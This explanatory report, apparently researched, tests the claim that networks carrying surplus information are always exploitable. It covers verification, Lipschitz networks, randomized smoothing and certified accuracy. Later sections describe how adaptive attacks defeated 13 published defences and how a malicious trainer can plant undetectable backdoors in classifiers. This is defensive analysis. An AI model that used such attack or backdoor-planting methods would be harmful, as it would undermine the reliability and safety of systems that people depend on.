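|---|---|---|
| x | 0.1 | 3.3 bits |
| x | 0.001 | 10.0 bits |
| x | 0.000001 | 19.9 bits |
| x/1,000 | 0.001 | 0 bits |

The next layer can recover x by multiplying by 1,000, even though the last layer seems to have discarded everything. Real activations have limited precision, so the true amount of information is finite, but it is still hard to measure. If 50,000 images all produce different activation vectors, the simplest estimate is log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits for every layer, whatever the layer does.

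David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved a limit that better estimators cannot overcome. A lower bound on mutual information that holds with high confidence for every distribution can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. For example, suppose again that 50,000 images produce 50,000 different vectors. Now draw 2.5 billion vectors at random from the layer's true distribution, and consider a second distribution that is uniform over those vectors. A sample of 50,000 from the second distribution would also contain no repeats about 61% of the time, and would then look just like the first sample. But the second distribution has an entropy of at most 31.2 bits. A method that reported much more than that from such samples would often be wrong about the second distribution, even if the true figure for the layer were thousands of bits. Certifying 1,000 bits in this way would take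 about 2⁵⁰⁰ images.

Showing that a layer has some surplus is much easier. If the 50,000 images are split into 25,000 random pairs, and the two images in every pair produce different activation vectors, the layer carries at least 13 bits with 95% confidence. If every image has one correct class out of ten, a minimal layer would carry at most 3.32 bits, so the surplus is at least 9.7 bits.

A layer can also pass a test of near-minimality. Suppose it produces only ten distinct vectors, one for each class, on 50,000 new images. Then, with 95% confidence, it produces other vectors on fewer than 6 images in 100,000. A layer of 512 neurons with 32-bit activations can hold at most 16,384 bits, so these rare cases add less than one bit on average, and the layer carries no more than about 4.3 bits. But this result applies only to images from the same distribution, and an attacked image is the kind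 of rare input on which the layer might produce another vector.

In *When sufficiency is insufficient*, Kalburge and Lengyel (2025) train separate networks, called probes, to recover information from a hidden layer, which avoids estimating mutual information. In one of their tasks, a network estimates a quantity from the activity of two groups of 50 simulated neurons. They can calculate the ideal answer, including its uncertainty, so they can check whether a probe recovers it. They also check whether a probe can recover the original input, because a layer that just copied its input would pass any test of sufficiency. They conclude that the hidden layers mostly re-encode the input instead of forming a minimal code for the answer. This method can refute minimality, since a successful probe proves that the information is present, but it can't prove minimality because a failed probe may just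 be too weak.

Raj's claim therefore has several possible meanings, with different answers.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the minimum for any task | false: researchers know it for XOR and can compute it for any network with one hidden layer of tanh neurons |
| No algorithm can find the minimum for a given ReLU network or finite table | false: an extremely slow search can |
| No algorithm finds it in polynomial time in every case | true if P ≠ NP, but typical cases may be easier |
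| Samples alone cannot establish the smallest network that is right on every input | proved, without assumptions about unseen inputs |
| Samples alone cannot establish the smallest network with roughly a given accuracy | false in principle, for weights of limited precision |
| Samples alone cannot certify that a layer is sufficient | proved, without assumptions about the labels |
| Samples alone cannot show that a layer has surplus information | false when each input has one correct label |

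## Can a designer rule out exploitable redundancy?

Nobody can find the smallest sufficient network for most real tasks, so practical networks will usually carry information their task does not need. Raj concludes that attackers will always be able to exploit these networks, but this does not follow, because a designer does not have to find the surplus to make it harmless. A designer can sometimes prove that no change within a perturbation budget alters a network's answer. Such a proof rules out every way of exploiting surplus information within that budget, even if nobody knows what the surplus is.

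In the two-feature example, the score x₁ + 20x₂ is 3 on the input (1, 0.1). The weights have a length of √(1² + 20²) ≈ 20.02, so an ℓ2 change of length r moves the score by at most 20.02r, and no change shorter than 3/20.02 ≈ 0.15 can flip the answer. For the score x₁ alone, the same calculation shows that no change shorter than 1 can flip it. The calculation uses only the score and the weights, so it doesn't require knowing which feature the task needs.

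### Checking a finished network exactly

Deep networks are harder to check because they respond differently to different inputs. Trying every attack is infeasible because, at a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which gives about 10^3,780 versions of a single image. An exact verifier instead uses the network's structure either to prove that no version changes the answer or to find one that does.

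When each ReLU in a network is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find the worst input. But 50 undecided neurons can have about 10^15 on-off patterns, so verifiers try to settle most cases with bounds.

Suppose a network computes the score 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|, and an attacker can move x from 0 to anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9. The score never falls below 0.1, so the positive answer is safe. There are several ways to try to prove this:

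- **Intervals.** Each ReLU outputs between 0 and 0.9, so the score is at least 1 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.8. This bound is too loose, because the two ReLUs can't both output 0.9.
- **Linear bounds.** Over this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 0.9)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (−x + 0.9)/2. When these are added, x cancels out and the score is at least 0.1.
- **Splitting.** If x is positive, the second ReLU is off, and if x is negative, the first is off. In each half, intervals alone give the bound 0.1.

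*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how the leading verifier combines linear bounds with splitting and processes thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Memory is often the limit. A layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, before the verifier stores any bounds.

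In 2017, Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs a gap in their argument and extends the result to very simple networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem remains NP-complete when no layer has more than four neurons. Making a network narrow therefore doesn't guarantee that checking it is practical.

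Surplus capacity can still make a network's robustness harder to prove in practice, even when it doesn't make the network easier to attack. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. The program takes stable neurons, which are always on or always off for the inputs in question, and makes them unstable. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023) instead presents a method for shrinking networks before verification, for example by merging stable neurons, which loses no precision.

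The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle it. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. It proved all 18 queries about the largest network, VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Those queries ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. But on two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 queries at a budget of 1/255, while another tool, ACT, settled all 200.

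### Limiting sensitivity by design

Designers can avoid this search by building a network with a known Lipschitz constant L. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the resulting guarantee for ℓ2 changes:

guaranteed radius = (highest class score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

One pass through the network gives both scores, but finding a useful L is difficult. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid bound, but usually a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next halves x₁ and doubles x₂. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is 2 × 2 = 4, which makes the guaranteed radius four times too small.

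Designers therefore favour orthogonal layers, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and train the network to produce large gaps between scores. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary ResNet-56 on one CIFAR-10 image. The ordinary network has a score gap of 10.2, but changing the image by about 0.07 removes it. The orthogonal network's answer is guaranteed to stay the same for any change to the image up to about 0.24.

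Orthogonal layers are reversible, so they discard no information about the input. A network with a robustness guarantee can therefore include layers that keep all their surplus information. The guarantee limits how much the network's scores can change when the input changes, whatever information the layers carry.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters. At an ℓ2 radius of 1, it raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. The approach does not extend easily to transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees as large as those of convolutional networks.

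### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier, including one too large to verify. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most likely classes under the noise. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no ℓ2 change smaller than

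R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, a Gaussian value falls less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With noise of 0.5 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

An attacker needs the smallest change to the input when a flat boundary separates the two classes. If 90% of the noisy copies stay on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations away, or 0.64 units. Moving the input that far makes the two classes equally likely.

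In the two-feature example, smoothing the score x₁ + 20x₂ with noise of 0.5 gives the correct class a probability of about 62%. The certified radius is 0.15, the same as without smoothing, so the method certifies the fragile classifier but does not make it more robust. Training on noisy inputs increases the radius to 1.005, because noise of 0.5 drowns out a feature as small as x₂ and the most accurate linear score becomes x₁ + 0.1x₂. This reduces the fragile feature's influence without anyone having to identify it.

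The noise has to be much larger than the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with noise of the same size as the attack hardly helped. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel value has a typical ℓ2 length of about 28, which is 43 times the guaranteed radius of 0.64.

The class probabilities have to be estimated from samples. The table shows the largest radius one can claim with 99.9% confidence at σ = 0.5, even if every noisy copy gets the same answer.

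| Noisy copies of the input | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |

According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing and Lipschitz networks give the best current guarantees against ℓ2 attacks.

### How much accuracy comes with a proof

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a proof that no input change within the budget alters the answer. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be both accurate and easy to verify. The budgets use the maximum norm. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

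| Images and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Robustness measured without a proof is much higher. The best CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's survey reaches 75.28% at 8/255, and the best ImageNet classifier in Reznik and colleagues' list reaches 62.3% at 4/255.

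The images that the verifier left undecided explain little of this gap at 8/255. Even if all of them were robust, the network in the third row would reach only 36.8% robust accuracy. Training a network so that its robustness could be proved evidently made it less accurate and less robust than the best adversarially trained ones. Undecided images matter more at 2/255, where the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%, so it may be more robust than the standard one. The best tool in the competition settled 38 of 60 queries about such networks. Of those 60, 36 had previously taken more than 100 seconds or remained undecided.

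Lipschitz networks improve slowly with more training data. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but Brau and colleagues stress that a stable answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy accounts for this because test images have labels. When a deployed network receives an unlabeled photograph, a user can calculate a radius for it without learning whether the answer is correct.

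Certificates also apply to one input at a time. The 35.49% in the table is based on 10,000 test images, so it should hold to within about one percentage point for new photographs from the same source. This estimate is useful if the photographs arrive at random, but an attacker who can choose the photograph will pick one that is not certified.

A guarantee in one norm also carries over poorly to another. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 guarantees safety only against maximum-norm changes of up to 0.64/√3,072, or about 2.9/255. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, the same radius covers changes of only about 0.4/255. Brightening every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by a tenth of its range hardly affects a person's ability to recognize it, but it moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 5.5, well outside the 0.64 radius.

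Raj describes a "perceptual ball" around each input that contains every version of it a person would treat as the same. Nobody can define this set, so researchers replace it with a ball measured by a norm. He says the most successful defence to date is to train a network to give the same answer throughout this ball, but he notes that attackers may still find changes outside it that people don't notice. He recommends measures based on human perception, especially for speech, where researchers know more about what listeners ignore.

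Verifiers can handle other kinds of change if someone can describe them mathematically. One set of competition queries uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 72. It also settled 99 of 100 queries about small camera movements, though those movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. For text, Brau and colleagues describe guarantees that cover a limited number of edits. Each proof covers only the changes described, so a poor generator of slanted digits would give a guarantee about the wrong images.

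The software may also differ from the mathematics. Most proofs assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified program and developed a method that accounts for rounding. Verifiers also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, even the winner gave one incorrect result, and another tool gave 94. The organisers now include queries with counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss, so that tools cannot safely report a network as robust just because PGD fails to find a counterexample.

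### Would a network without surplus be safe?

The one-neuron layer in the two-feature example has no surplus, but an attacker can still fool it. *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer et al., 2018) gives a more general reason why removing surplus may not be enough. Its argument requires only that a network make some errors, whichever features it uses.

Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. Each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√500 ≈ 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator, whichever direction is called north. If the errors form a cap around the north pole, the cap begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of about 0.10. The half of all points that lie north of the equator are then either in the cap or within about 0.1 of it. By a classical theorem, no other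 arrangement of the errors keeps them farther from the other points, so at least half of all points lie within about 0.1 of an error, while two random points are typically 1.4 apart.

Reducing the errors helps surprisingly little. Even at one error in a million, the distance is only about 0.21. On such data, removing surplus would protect a network only if it also removed almost every error.

The argument can fail for real data in several ways. It fails if the classifier makes no errors, or if its errors are confined to a separate cluster. For example, if the data form 100 equally common clusters with wide gaps between them and the classifier gets one whole cluster wrong, its error rate is 1%, but inputs in the other 99 clusters are far from any error.

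The distance to the nearest error also depends on the number of dimensions. If CIFAR-10 images were spread evenly over a sphere in all 3,072 dimensions, with a radius of about 14 units, a 1% error rate would put half of them within about 0.6 units of an error, close to the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With the same radius and error rate in 20 dimensions, which is within the range that Haldar and colleagues estimate for local variation, the distance would be about 7 units. People provide further evidence that the high-dimensional result does not apply to photographs. They misclassify some photographs too, so if it did apply, tiny changes should often fool people as well.

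A network can be vulnerable even if the argument does not apply to it, because attackers can also use inputs that never occur naturally. In the two-feature example, the score x₁ + 20x₂ makes no errors on natural inputs, but an attacker can still cause an error with an unnatural one.

### Defences without a proof

Defences have a poor record when the only evidence for them is that attacks failed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) examined 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences. Nearly all the original papers had tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all 13 defences and found that most gave no extra robustness.

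One of the defences, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended this to make the output jump unpredictably, so that gradients would be useless to an attacker, rather than to remove redundancy. Other defences added redundancy, for example by representing classes with error-correcting codes or by combining several deliberately different networks, but they also failed.

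The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, but no single attack would have defeated every defence. An automatic test such as AutoAttack therefore cannot replace an attacker who studies the defence. Tramèr and colleagues also found that several defences made adversarial training less effective when combined with it, because the attacks used in training were too weak.

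This record is a good reason to distrust a new defence that has no proof. It does not show that every network is exploitable, because the researchers chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas and allow that some of the techniques may work in another form. A better attack cannot overturn a valid proof, but it can expose a mistake in the proof or the software.

### Weaknesses that a trainer hides on purpose

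A network obtained from another party may also contain a weakness planted on purpose. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can hide such a weakness so that no efficient test can detect it. Tanay and colleagues had already showed with their altered networks that good performance on natural inputs does not rule out a hidden weakness.

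The theorem also limits verifiers. An efficient verifier cannot certify the tampered version of such a network, because the weakness is real. If it could certify the honest version, the difference between the two results would reveal the tampering, which the theorem rules out. The verifier must therefore fail on the honest version too. The theorem doesn't imply that honest training creates hidden weaknesses of this kind.

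A user may be able to remove a weakness without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for some tasks whose correct answers follow a simple enough mathematical pattern. Randomized smoothing has a similar advantage, because its guarantee holds whatever the original classifier does. Calculating a certificate from weights supplied by someone else is riskier, because Murray showed that an attacker who controls the weights can exploit rounding to obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard budgets.

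### Can one robust layer protect the rest?

Raj claims that a network needs one perfect layer to be safe. Similarly, a designer might hope to make only the early layers robust. *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness* (Craig, Andle and colleagues, 2023) calls the first layers of a network semirobust if some function of their output still agrees with the correct label, on average, under the worst attack within the budget.

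Robust information is therefore available, but the later layers may not use it. In the two-feature example, a first layer that outputs both x₁ and x₂ is semirobust because x₁ alone withstands small attacks, but the network is still fragile if the next layer computes x₁ + 20x₂.

Craig and colleagues prove that if the early layers are robust and the later layers depend strongly enough on them, the later layers are robust too. In their experiments, robust early layers also made the whole network more robust. But the theorem assumes much of its conclusion. One condition requires the average agreement with the label under attack to rise by at least 1 from each layer to the next. If the layers' predictions range from −1 to 1, the agreement can't exceed 1, so no network whose early layers already have positive agreement can meet the condition. If the predictions can take larger values, a network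 can meet it, but the designer must already know that the later layers do well under attack.

A safer approach is to limit how far an attack can move the early layers' output, then check the later layers over that distance. If the early layers have a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, an input change of 0.4 moves their output by at most 0.2. The network is safe from attacks of that size if no change of up to 0.2 in that output alters the final answer. Both steps are necessary because later layers can amplify a small change.

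In the ideal case, a layer produces exactly the same output for every attacked version of an image. The later layers then receive identical input and give the same answer, however fragile they are. One such layer can therefore be enough, as Raj suggests. It can still carry information the task doesn't need. For example, its output could encode a dog's breed when the task requires only the label "dog", provided that no attack within the budget changes the encoded breed.

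### What a designer can promise

A designer of a small image classifier can now promise, for example, that on about 66% of new photographs from the same source, the network will give the correct answer and no change of up to 2/255 per pixel will alter it. The promise depends on a correct verifier and on allowing for rounding. For a larger classifier, smoothing can support a similar promise about ℓ2 changes, but that promise has a small chance of being wrong, and smoothing requires many passes through the network for each image.

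No designer can promise that a network will withstand every change a person would ignore, because nobody can specify all those changes. At the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 8/255, the accuracy that can be proved is still far below the accuracy of the best networks. For those networks, a designer can only report the share of images on which the strongest known attacks failed.

Raj's conclusion is therefore wrong if "exploitable" means that an attacker can always succeed within a stated perturbation budget, since verifiers have proved this impossible for many inputs. If it means that some unnoticeable change will always work, nobody has proved or refuted it. Finding the minimal network would not settle the question, because a network without redundancy would still need a proof that it responds correctly to inputs outside the natural data.
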